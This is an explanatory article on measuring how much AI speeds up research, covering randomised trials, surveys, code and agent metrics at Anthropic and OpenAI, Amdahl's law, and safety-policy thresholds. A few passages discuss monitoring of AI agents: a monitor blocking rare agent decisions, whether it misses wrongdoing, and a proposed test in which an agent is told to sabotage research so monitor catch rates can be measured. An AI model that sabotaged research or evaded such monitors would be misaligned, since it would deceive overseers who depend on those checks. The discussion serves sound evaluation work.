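None of this shows how large the true effect is. METR is probably right that its estimates are too low, because people withhold tasks on which they expect AI to help. Participants in the first trial wrongly expected AI to speed them up, but their expectations did identify the tasks on which it slowed them down least. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts METR's overall speedup at 6%, or 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and people. The adjustment deliberately uses assumptions that favor high values, and the post doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

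In July 2026 Kwa wrote that a randomised trial of AI's effect could no longer be run because programmers preferred to use AI. METR's figures therefore describe the tools of late 2025, which were several generations behind the models OpenAI's researchers were using when the company announced its intern.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested AI assistance in research outside software. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of biological procedures without human guidance. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The researchers wanted to find out whether AI makes it easier for beginners to acquire skills that some people might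 misuse.

The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Two more successes in the language-model group would have given it the higher rate. The interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

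Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results for individual steps are more informative. People with language models got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. They also finished that procedure about six days earlier. A statistical model that combines all the tasks estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

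The evidence therefore suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, probably because beginners learn manual techniques better by watching them. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models came to consider the models less useful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

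Novices are a poor stand-in for researchers who supervise an automated intern, because they often can't tell that an answer is wrong, and the models in this trial gave them many incorrect DNA sequences. The trial is more useful as an example of method. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together before testing, so the judges didn't know which ones came from people who had used AI. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main measure before the participants started, which prevented them from choosing a more flattering one later.

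### Trials with working researchers

Very few randomised trials have tested AI assistance on working researchers, and the largest doesn't measure time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 31,020 scientific manuscripts that researchers had posted online in early 2024. The team picked half of the manuscripts at random and emailed their authors a link to AI feedback on their paper. Over the next month, these authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than the others. Revisions are rare, so the difference is about one extra revision for every 200 papers.

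Wang and colleagues count everyone who received the email, including those who never opened it, so the effect on those who read it was presumably larger. The increase came mostly from early-career authors and authors in regions where English isn't the main language. The trial shows that AI feedback can prompt researchers to revise, but it doesn't show whether the papers improved or how many hours anyone saved.

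Studies of work closer to an intern's are much smaller. *Dr. Claw* (2026), which describes a workspace where AI agents help with research, compares seven doctoral-level AI researchers working with and without the workspace. The team logged the participants' times with the agents as they worked, but the participants reported their times without AI from memory. Remembered times are a weak basis for comparison, given how badly METR's programmers misjudged the effect of AI on their own work.

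*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* cites a 2026 experiment with 69 students, researchers and professional developers, in which AI more than doubled the median completeness of their tasks. The result is encouraging, but it concerns completeness rather than time saved, and it comes from a mixed group. None of these studies shows how much faster a skilled AI researcher finishes a multi-day task when using an agent, which is what a buyer of an automated intern would most want to know.

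### Designing a trial today

A trial of three-day tasks needs a lot of paid time, unless AI has a large effect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect β, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / β²

tasks, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of completion time after the correction for difficulty. METR's 2025 interval implies a σ of about 0.6. To detect a 20% reduction in time, for which β is −0.223, a trial would then need about 114 tasks in each group. At 24 hours per task, reduced by a fifth with AI, that is about 4,900 hours of work, or almost $740,000 at METR's original rate of pay. If AI halves the time, 12 tasks per group are enough, and the cost falls to about $65,000. The formula is rough for such small groups, but a company that believes in a very large effect could test it cheaply.

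The experimenters also have to decide what each coin flip assigns. If it assigns individual tasks, each researcher can be compared with herself, which removes much of the noise, but she can withhold tasks from the experiment. If it assigns people to work with or without AI throughout, they can't choose which tasks to withhold, but more of them may refuse to take part, and a few unusually fast researchers in one group can distort the result. Assigning whole weeks is a compromise. The researcher's manager lists each week's work before the flip, so neither of them can save the tedious tasks for a week with AI.

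Fixing the tasks in advance also separates time saved from extra output. If the researcher finishes early and writes twenty small programs, the experimenters can record them separately and ask her colleagues what they are worth. The strictest version gives everyone the same tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) used this design to test GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, by having every participant write the same simple web server. Becker and colleagues say that Copilot made participants 56% faster, but object that such a task is unlike most software work and that the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

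Experiments can also use a fixed set of more realistic tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 published papers in a random order set beforehand. Two or three of them attempted each paper, at least one by hand and at least one with an agent. The five also wrote the study, so they may have hoped for a particular outcome.

Trials could add a group in which the agent does most of the work. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a large exercise by Brodeur and colleagues that compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams. In a trial of an automated intern, comparing the AI-assisted and AI-led groups would show whether a researcher's closer involvement is worth the time.

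Time is hard to measure when a researcher runs several agents at once. Suppose she supervises three agents for an eight-hour day, and each completes a task that would have taken her six hours. Each task took eight hours from start to finish, so AI appears to have slowed her down by a third. But she spent eight hours on all three, or 2 hours and 40 minutes per task, a saving of 56%. METR's participants ran into this problem when they worked on something else while an agent was busy. Assigning whole weeks helps because the experimenters can compare the hours she needed for the full list of tasks. They should also record how long each result took to arrive, since a colleague may be waiting for it.

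Comparing times makes sense only if the work is equally good. Some participants in METR's second trial said they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests when they had AI. For the ten programmers in the first trial with both kinds of task, Kwa estimated that completed changes to the code were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with AI. Longer code isn't necessarily worse, but somebody has to maintain it. The measured time should therefore include everything until a reviewer who doesn't know whether the researcher used AI has accepted the work. METR's first trial did count the time programmers spent on changes after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and nine without it.

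Some drawbacks appear only when somebody builds on the result. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 59 computer science students, 11 of them doctoral students, wrote a program and later extended it. Coding agents made the students more productive at first, but the students understood their code less well and found it harder to extend. A trial with researchers could include a follow-up task a few weeks later and count the time spent on both tasks.

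Results also go out of date quickly. METR's first trial used models from early 2025, and the second trial's estimates did not come out until a year later. New models were released during the eight-week biology trial, and Hong and colleagues let participants use them. Experimenters can get a clearer result by using one model throughout, but people may have stopped using that model by publication. A better plan is to repeat a short trial every few months with new tasks of the same kind, and to name the models used when publishing each estimate.

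Repeated trials would also need to track how quickly the group without AI works. Researchers who have delegated most of their coding for a year may have become slower at coding by hand, which would make AI appear to save more time even if the agents had not improved.

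## Estimating productivity from surveys and work records

If a company's researchers refuse to work without AI, the company can still ask them how much AI helps and count what their agents produce. Both methods cost much less than a trial and can cover a new model within weeks. But neither measures what the same people would have done without AI, because survey respondents have to imagine it and work records don't show it.

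### Asking the researchers

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about 4x. The question was fairly careful, because it excluded work that people took on only because AI made it easy. But respondents still had to estimate their output without AI, and many had probably not worked that way for a year or more.

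Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact meaning of the question, and it cites METR's research showing that developers overestimate their gains. The programmers in METR's first trial overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 / 0.84). Dividing 4x by that factor gives 2.7x, but this is only a guess, because nobody knows whether the same factor applies to better tools and much larger gains.

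A second question could have revealed some of the exaggeration, because few people who answer "4x" have probably worked out how many hours that would save them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes surveys that ask researchers for both their percentage speedup and the hours AI saves them each week. A researcher who produces four times as much in a 40-hour week does work that would otherwise take 160 hours, so AI saves her 120. If she says it saves her ten, her answer implies that her output has risen by only a quarter.

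Another way to check the 4x productivity figure is to look for its effect on Anthropic's overall progress. Anthropic has said that its staff would need roughly ten times the uplift it observes before that progress doubled. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speedup of everyone's work would be enough. If that guess is right, a true 4x gain should already be visible in the pace of new models.

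Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little danger of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and cited a survey of employees who used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

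Sample size matters most when nearly everybody gives the same answer. If 20 people respond and none of them thinks the model could replace a colleague, up to 14% of all staff might still think so, at 95% confidence. With 130 respondents, the limit would be about 2%. Coarse answer options lose information whatever the sample size. People would answer "no" to a question about full replacement whether the model does a tenth of a job or nine tenths of it. METR objected to the whole argument for a similar reason, since AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

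METR recommended a larger sample, a different framing and finer answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. The calibration problem will be the hardest to fix, because a larger sample doesn't correct an error that respondents share. If everyone overestimates by half, the average of a thousand responses will still be too high by half.

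*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that by October, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, it means they do in one day what would otherwise take more than two working weeks.

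METR saw these polls during an assessment at Anthropic and considered them very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a faster company. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. The doubling between the polls may be better evidence than the 12x figure, since people who exaggerate probably do so each time. But the employees who get the newest model first may also be the keenest users.

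### Counting code

Code leaves better records than most research work. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Lines merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked for longer by themselves. Given this timing, Claude probably caused most of the increase.

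Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. AI-written code also tends to be longer. Kwa estimates that it is between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long for METR's programmers. If the same held at Anthropic, eight times as many lines would equal between 3.1 and 6.6 times as many changes of the old size. Some of those would be changes that nobody needed before.

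The rest of the industry is producing far more code too. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the average weekly rate in 2025. Few people would claim that the amount of useful software being produced has grown that much.

Claude's 80% share of the code would mean that each person can produce five times as much only if every line were worth the same and supervising Claude took no time. An October 2025 post on the Redwood Research blog included a guess that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate much low-value code. The models have improved a lot since then, so the guess may now be too low, but lines of code still differ in value.

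The two code figures alone don't even establish that people write less code. If Claude's share were exactly 80%, the lines not credited to it would be a fifth of an eightfold total, or 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Anthropic explains that this remainder includes automatically generated code and some lines that Claude wrote but wasn't credited with. One employee said in the spring that they had written no code for about five months. So people probably do write much less code.

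Sometimes the records contain a result that is easier to value. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. That reduction benefits customers, and Anthropic could measure it without estimating how long the work would have taken by hand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but counting this as four years saved would be wrong because nobody would have spent that long on them.

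### Counting agents and experiments

OpenAI adds up how long its agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. For one researcher, the mid-August figure would mean 24.8 hours of agent time per workday, roughly what a single agent would accumulate by running day and night. Three agents running during office hours would produce nearly the same total, but she would have to supervise them differently.

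Running time measures how long agents work rather than what they produce. An agent that takes four hours instead of two for the same repair adds twice as much to the total, and time spent on failed attempts counts the same as time spent on successful ones. If five agents try the same idea and the researcher keeps one result, the time of all five counts. OpenAI also reports that more researchers are running four or more agents at once. This may mean that the agents need less attention, or that researchers no longer give them enough.

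The median researcher's bill of over $600 a day comes to about $150,000 in a year of 250 working days. A company that kept paying that much per researcher would presumably believe it benefited, but the researchers don't pay the bill themselves. Spending at the 90th percentile is more than ten times as high, and the bills don't show whether those researchers are ten times as productive or just less careful with money.

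Counting experiments measures research more directly than counting tokens or hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data that go back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that the increase coincided with greater use of Codex, but that its computing power had also grown significantly. More chips allow more experiments even if nobody becomes more productive. The average would also rise if researchers split one large experiment into ten small ones, or if people who run only one or two experiments stopped running any and so no longer counted as active experimenters.

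High-level planning makes up very little of the agents' output, but OpenAI measures that output in tokens, and stating a decision takes few of them. An agent that watches a training run may write millions of tokens of routine notes, while a decision such as "drop the second idea and scale up the first" takes about a dozen. The agents could therefore influence planning more than one would expect from its share of the tokens.

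Total chip use can be a poor measure of changes in researchers' work. In August, OpenAI restricted work with its GPT-6 Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to those models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. Researchers used more chips on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Total use was almost unchanged, although many people must have changed what they were working on.

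| Figure | What it counts | How it can rise without better research |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer | lines | wordier code, or code that nobody needed before |
| AI's share of merged code | lines credited to the AI | more AI-written code of little value |
| Agent-workdays | running time | slower agents, failed or duplicate attempts |
| Spending on agents per day | tokens, at list prices | longer outputs, less care about cost |
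| Experiments per experimenter | runs started | more chips, smaller experiments |

OpenAI's most informative record may be the number of daily posts in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. That number fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Researchers who no longer need to ask have probably solved their problems with an agent, and the colleagues who used to answer have saved time too. But some researchers may now be accepting wrong answers that a colleague would have corrected.

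### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which is meant to cover all of its AI research and development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. By August, Claude led 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so between 64% and 74% of the work was at level 3, and people still directed most of it closely.

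According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. These records cover work that never appears in code, but they were not written to show who did what. A message that Claude found a bug overnight may leave out the hour a colleague had spent narrowing down the search. People also tend to mention successes more than abandoned attempts.

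Anthropic's own models then assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties the company acknowledges, along with the lack of a standard method. The line between levels 3 and 4 is blurred, so even a mild bias could change the result substantially. If Claude really led 10% of the work and the judge wrongly counted 18% of the rest as led by Claude, the index would be 26%. People could check for this bias by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing the judge's ratings. With 200 tasks, their estimate of the share led by Claude would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

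Any share of "work" also depends on how much weight each task gets. If AI leads 26 one-hour tasks in a laboratory and people direct another 74 that take ten hours each, AI leads 26% of the tasks but only 3.4% of the hours. Weighting by importance could raise or lower the share, because a one-hour decision about a training run may matter more than a month of routine programming. A published index should therefore include its weights, and preferably the results under two or three alternative weightings.

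The share of tasks led by AI can rise even if people hand over none of their old work. For example, a team might do 100 tasks and direct the AI closely on all of them. If it then adds 35 small programs that it would never have written by hand and lets the AI lead those, AI leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. A reader of the Redwood Research blog objected more generally to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", because having AI changes which work a company does.

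The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also look more dramatic than the underlying change, because the share of tasks above a threshold rises slowly while most tasks are far below it and very quickly when the bulk of them reaches it. If the levels are evenly spaced and the tasks are spread around their average in a bell curve, the August figures imply a standard deviation of about half a level. Assuming the same spread in February, the average task rose by roughly nine tenths of a level in those six months. An equal rise over the next six months would take the share at level 4 or above from 26% to about 85%, even though the average would be rising no faster than before.

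The figure for level 5 is zero partly because the company chooses to keep people involved. Work counts as level 5 only if no person takes part, even in choosing the problem or deploying the solution. As long as the company requires someone to approve the result, the figure will stay at zero, however capable Claude becomes.

Despite these weaknesses, the index is more useful than a count of lines because it is about who does which part of the work. Rating errors alone are also unlikely to explain a rise this large if the same judge applied the same standard to both months. Anthropic plans to keep publishing the index. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company thinks other laboratories could produce the same measure, with validation by third parties. Nobody can currently compare Anthropic with OpenAI this way because, although both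 borrow from Epoch AI's proposal, OpenAI counts tokens in each phase and Anthropic rates levels.

### Reading the figures together

Chan and colleagues published their proposal in March 2026, before most of these figures existed. One co-author, Joe Kwon, also helped write Epoch AI's list of research tasks. The proposal describes 14 metrics and their weaknesses. The metrics range from benchmark scores to counts of incidents in which an AI system tried to sabotage research. Chan and colleagues argue that the metrics are most useful in combination. For instance, an increase in AI's role in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also becoming more common.

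The same approach helps with productivity. The table pairs figures that companies already publish with others from Chan and colleagues' list.

| Published figure | Figure to read beside it | What the pair would reveal | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimates of their speedup | how they divide their hours, from time-tracking software | whether time saved on coding returns as time spent on review | an outside body that runs the survey and the tracking |
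| Merged code | defects in a random sample, by kind of review | whether more code means more code that works | outside engineers with access to the sample |
| Agents' running time | how computing power divides between training, experiments and agents | whether agents take a growing part or everything is growing | auditors with access to the usage logs |
| Experiments per person | computing power needed to reach a fixed score | whether more experiments lead to better methods | evaluators who can test the models |
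| Share of work that AI leads | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and what it may do without approval | whether the work it leads includes important choices | officials who receive the data in confidence |

Records of defects would be especially valuable, because without them nobody can work out the downsides of delegating work to AI. Chan and colleagues suggest recording what kind of review each piece of AI work received, what defects it had, how serious they were, and whether they were found before or after the work went into use. If the amount of code grows eightfold and the rate of defects per line stays the same, a company has eight times as many defects to find. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck. Defects are fairly easy to define for code, but researchers can disagree for years about whether an analysis is wrong.

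One metric is the capital share, which is the cost of computing divided by all spending on research and development. Ignoring other costs, a laboratory that spends $100 million on staff and $300 million on computing has a capital share of 75%. If its computing spending rises to $700 million, the share becomes 87.5%. The increase could come from automation or from training a bigger model. A breakdown of the additional $400 million would show which, since spending on running agents would suggest automation.

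Anthropic published a small part of such a breakdown with its index. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Safety researchers may therefore rely on agents more heavily than their colleagues, relative to the computing power they use. However, one week is limited evidence, and Anthropic warns that some safety research depends more on researchers than on computing power.

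The company also counts how often its monitoring system stops an agent. In August, around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and the system blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, or some 21,000 out of a billion. The low rate may mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong, or that the monitor misses much of what they do wrong. To help determine which, Chan and colleagues propose telling an agent to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the company's systems and recording how often the monitor catches it.

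All of these figures describe effort, spending or supervision, so whether the models get better has to be measured separately. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed measuring this by how well its models predict the next token in text they have not seen, which is the skill taught in the first and largest stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct token rose from 37% to over 45%.

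A result like this is harder to inflate with busywork than a count of experiments, but it leaves out everything after the first stage of training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite almost three years of improvements between them. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. And a better score may come from more chips, so no one can credit the researchers or their agents without also seeing the spending figures.

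### Who can check the figures

The figures that are easiest to publish tend to reveal the least. Chan and colleagues consider staff surveys highly feasible and not very sensitive, and companies with good results may be glad to share them. They consider data on how a company divides its computing power, and on AI's part in major decisions, highly sensitive because competitors could learn from it. They recommend reporting this data to governments confidentially, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published. Outsiders can estimate some of the other figures, such as the rough number of researchers at a company, from public LinkedIn profiles.

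Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their productivity figures. A high figure attracts investors and recruits, while a low one may keep regulators away or postpone obligations under a company's own safety policy. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is an example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but said it was still less than twofold, while in the private version it put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

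METR read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that research was running at 1.97 times the earlier pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was true, but a factor of two was close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

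The broadest outside check so far is the assessment in which METR saw the Slack polls. A small team spent 11 weeks on it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. This combination is close to what Chan and colleagues had asked for, and it let METR compare the employees' 12x figure with evidence about the models themselves.

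But readers can't repeat the exercise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

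Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company long term, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and monitor figures such as the index. This would let one organisation check another's interpretation of the same records, which is the best alternative to publishing them. The evaluators could also rate their own sample of tasks for the index before seeing Claude's ratings.

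Even well-checked records lag, because they describe automation that has already happened. Anthropic seems to agree. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met its safety policy's threshold for a doubled pace of progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

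## From faster tasks to faster research

A researcher whose agent writes code four times as fast doesn't finish her projects four times as fast, because she still has to choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, but it applies to any job in which only some of the work gets faster. If a fraction f of the original time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

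1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 of them for work that an agent makes four times as fast. Those 60 hours shrink to 15 and the other 40 remain, so the project takes 55 hours and goes about 1.8 times as fast. Other values give:

| Share of the work that speeds up | Twice as fast | 4 times | 10 times | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
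| 60% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

The formula uses the share of time that the accelerated work took before the researcher had the agent. In the example, that work takes only 27% of her time once she has the agent (15 of 55 hours). Someone who asked her today how she spends her week and put 27% into the formula would get a gain of 1.26 instead of 1.8. OpenAI expects its researchers' effort to shift in a similar way toward the tasks that are hardest to automate, which would become the important bottlenecks.

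### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that the other 40 hours stay at 40 and that people do the same mix of work as before. Limited computing power can make the gain smaller. If a team's chips can run 12 experiments a week and it already runs 10, it can do only 20% more experiments, however quickly its agents write code. This limit matters because experiments use most of the chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. It also cites an inconclusive attempt to measure how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

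More code and results also mean more to check. If checking adds ten hours to the 40 hours, the project takes 65 hours and the gain falls from 1.8 to about 1.5.

New tasks can raise the gain above what Amdahl's law predicts. METR's engineer divides the day between documents and pull requests. Amdahl's law gives a 67% gain on the old tasks, but the value of the day's work rises by 124% because the engineer writes more pull requests. A research team might similarly test ideas that once seemed too unlikely to justify a week of coding. Whether this helps depends on how many of those ideas were worth testing.

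### Following the output in software

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

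That figure includes changes that affected everyone, whether they used AI or not. He and colleagues adjust for these changes by comparing developers with coworkers in the same month, which gives their main estimate of 1.46 times. Two other methods compare AI adopters only with people who had not yet adopted it. They give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

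The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the data don't show what the added code was worth. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

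The company got faster partly because people did less of the checking. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss many problems that take longer to appear.

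Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the work further, with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The gains shrink at every stage between writing code and releasing a product:

| Stage | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
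|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The two percentages are not quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the team did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because these cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still more than four times the increase in releases.

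Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching amount of human work, and at a high value, code could largely replace that work. A simplified version with one stage shows what 0.25 implies. If code and human effort start out equally important, human effort stays the same and the amount of code rises by a factor of m, output rises by a factor of

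(0.5 × m⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Output rises by 24% with 2.8 times as much code, and by only 26% with unlimited code. Better coding agents would then add almost nothing until they also took over some of the later work.

The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

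### How far this applies to research

In an AI laboratory, the equivalent of a software release is an improvement that passes testing and goes into a main training run. Writing code is an early stage here too, and someone has to judge the results. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, and research differs from software development in several ways.

Some of the differences favour research. A laboratory can use a good method itself, without waiting for the public to discover it. One excellent idea can make up for many failures, whereas a large number of unused apps is worth little. Much research code is also fairly new, which seems to help. At He and colleagues' company, AI adoption raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones.

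Research is also harder to speed up because an experiment can require reserving a thousand chips, which releasing an app does not. Users soon notice if an app crashes, but a false research result can look convincing for months and lead colleagues to build on it. Reducing human review, as the software company did, would therefore be riskier in a laboratory. Given the two studies, much of a gain in coding is probably lost before it leads to better models, but the 30% is not an estimate of how much faster research goes.

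### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic has to judge the pace of research more directly, because its safety policy has a threshold at double the earlier rate of AI progress. Its safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, the *System Card* (2026) dated 22 September, says the company had measured no "sustained AI-attributable" doubling in how fast it develops AI. It also says the model is far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

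The card's summary bases this conclusion on the internal measures, consistent findings from outside testing, and a comparison with the previous model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR among the outside evaluators. Opus 5.5 was "at or slightly above" Claude Mythos 5.1 in AI research. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had found that model's effect on the company's research in line with current trends. In July, Anthropic had also concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. Comparing each model with the previous one is reasonable for a single release, but several small improvements can add up to a large one.

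"AI-attributable" is the hardest part to establish, because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI. If a company's models improve 2.2 times as fast as before, but extra chips and staff would have raised the pace by 30% anyway, AI's contribution is 2.2 / 1.3, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If they would have raised it by only 5%, AI's contribution is about 2.1, which is above it. It also takes time to establish that a gain is "sustained", because new models come out at irregular intervals. A laboratory that had become 1.8 times as fast, as in the example at the start, would be below the threshold and have nothing to report.

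Anthropic announced its next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company again decided that it had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi disputes this because METR had estimated days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, but thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability.

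The next day, Anthropic determined in a filing that it had met the threshold after all. The two statements may be compatible, since the system card covers a particular model and the filing covers the company's overall progress. Still, the estimate was 1.9 and a value of 3 was possible, so nobody could be confident that the true factor was below two.

Benchmark results are also inconclusive. IFP, a US think tank, noted in August that Anthropic's own measurements showed its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. One company can pull ahead without changing the trend for the whole field. Research may also have become harder, in which case some of the AI assistance may go towards maintaining the old pace.

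### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

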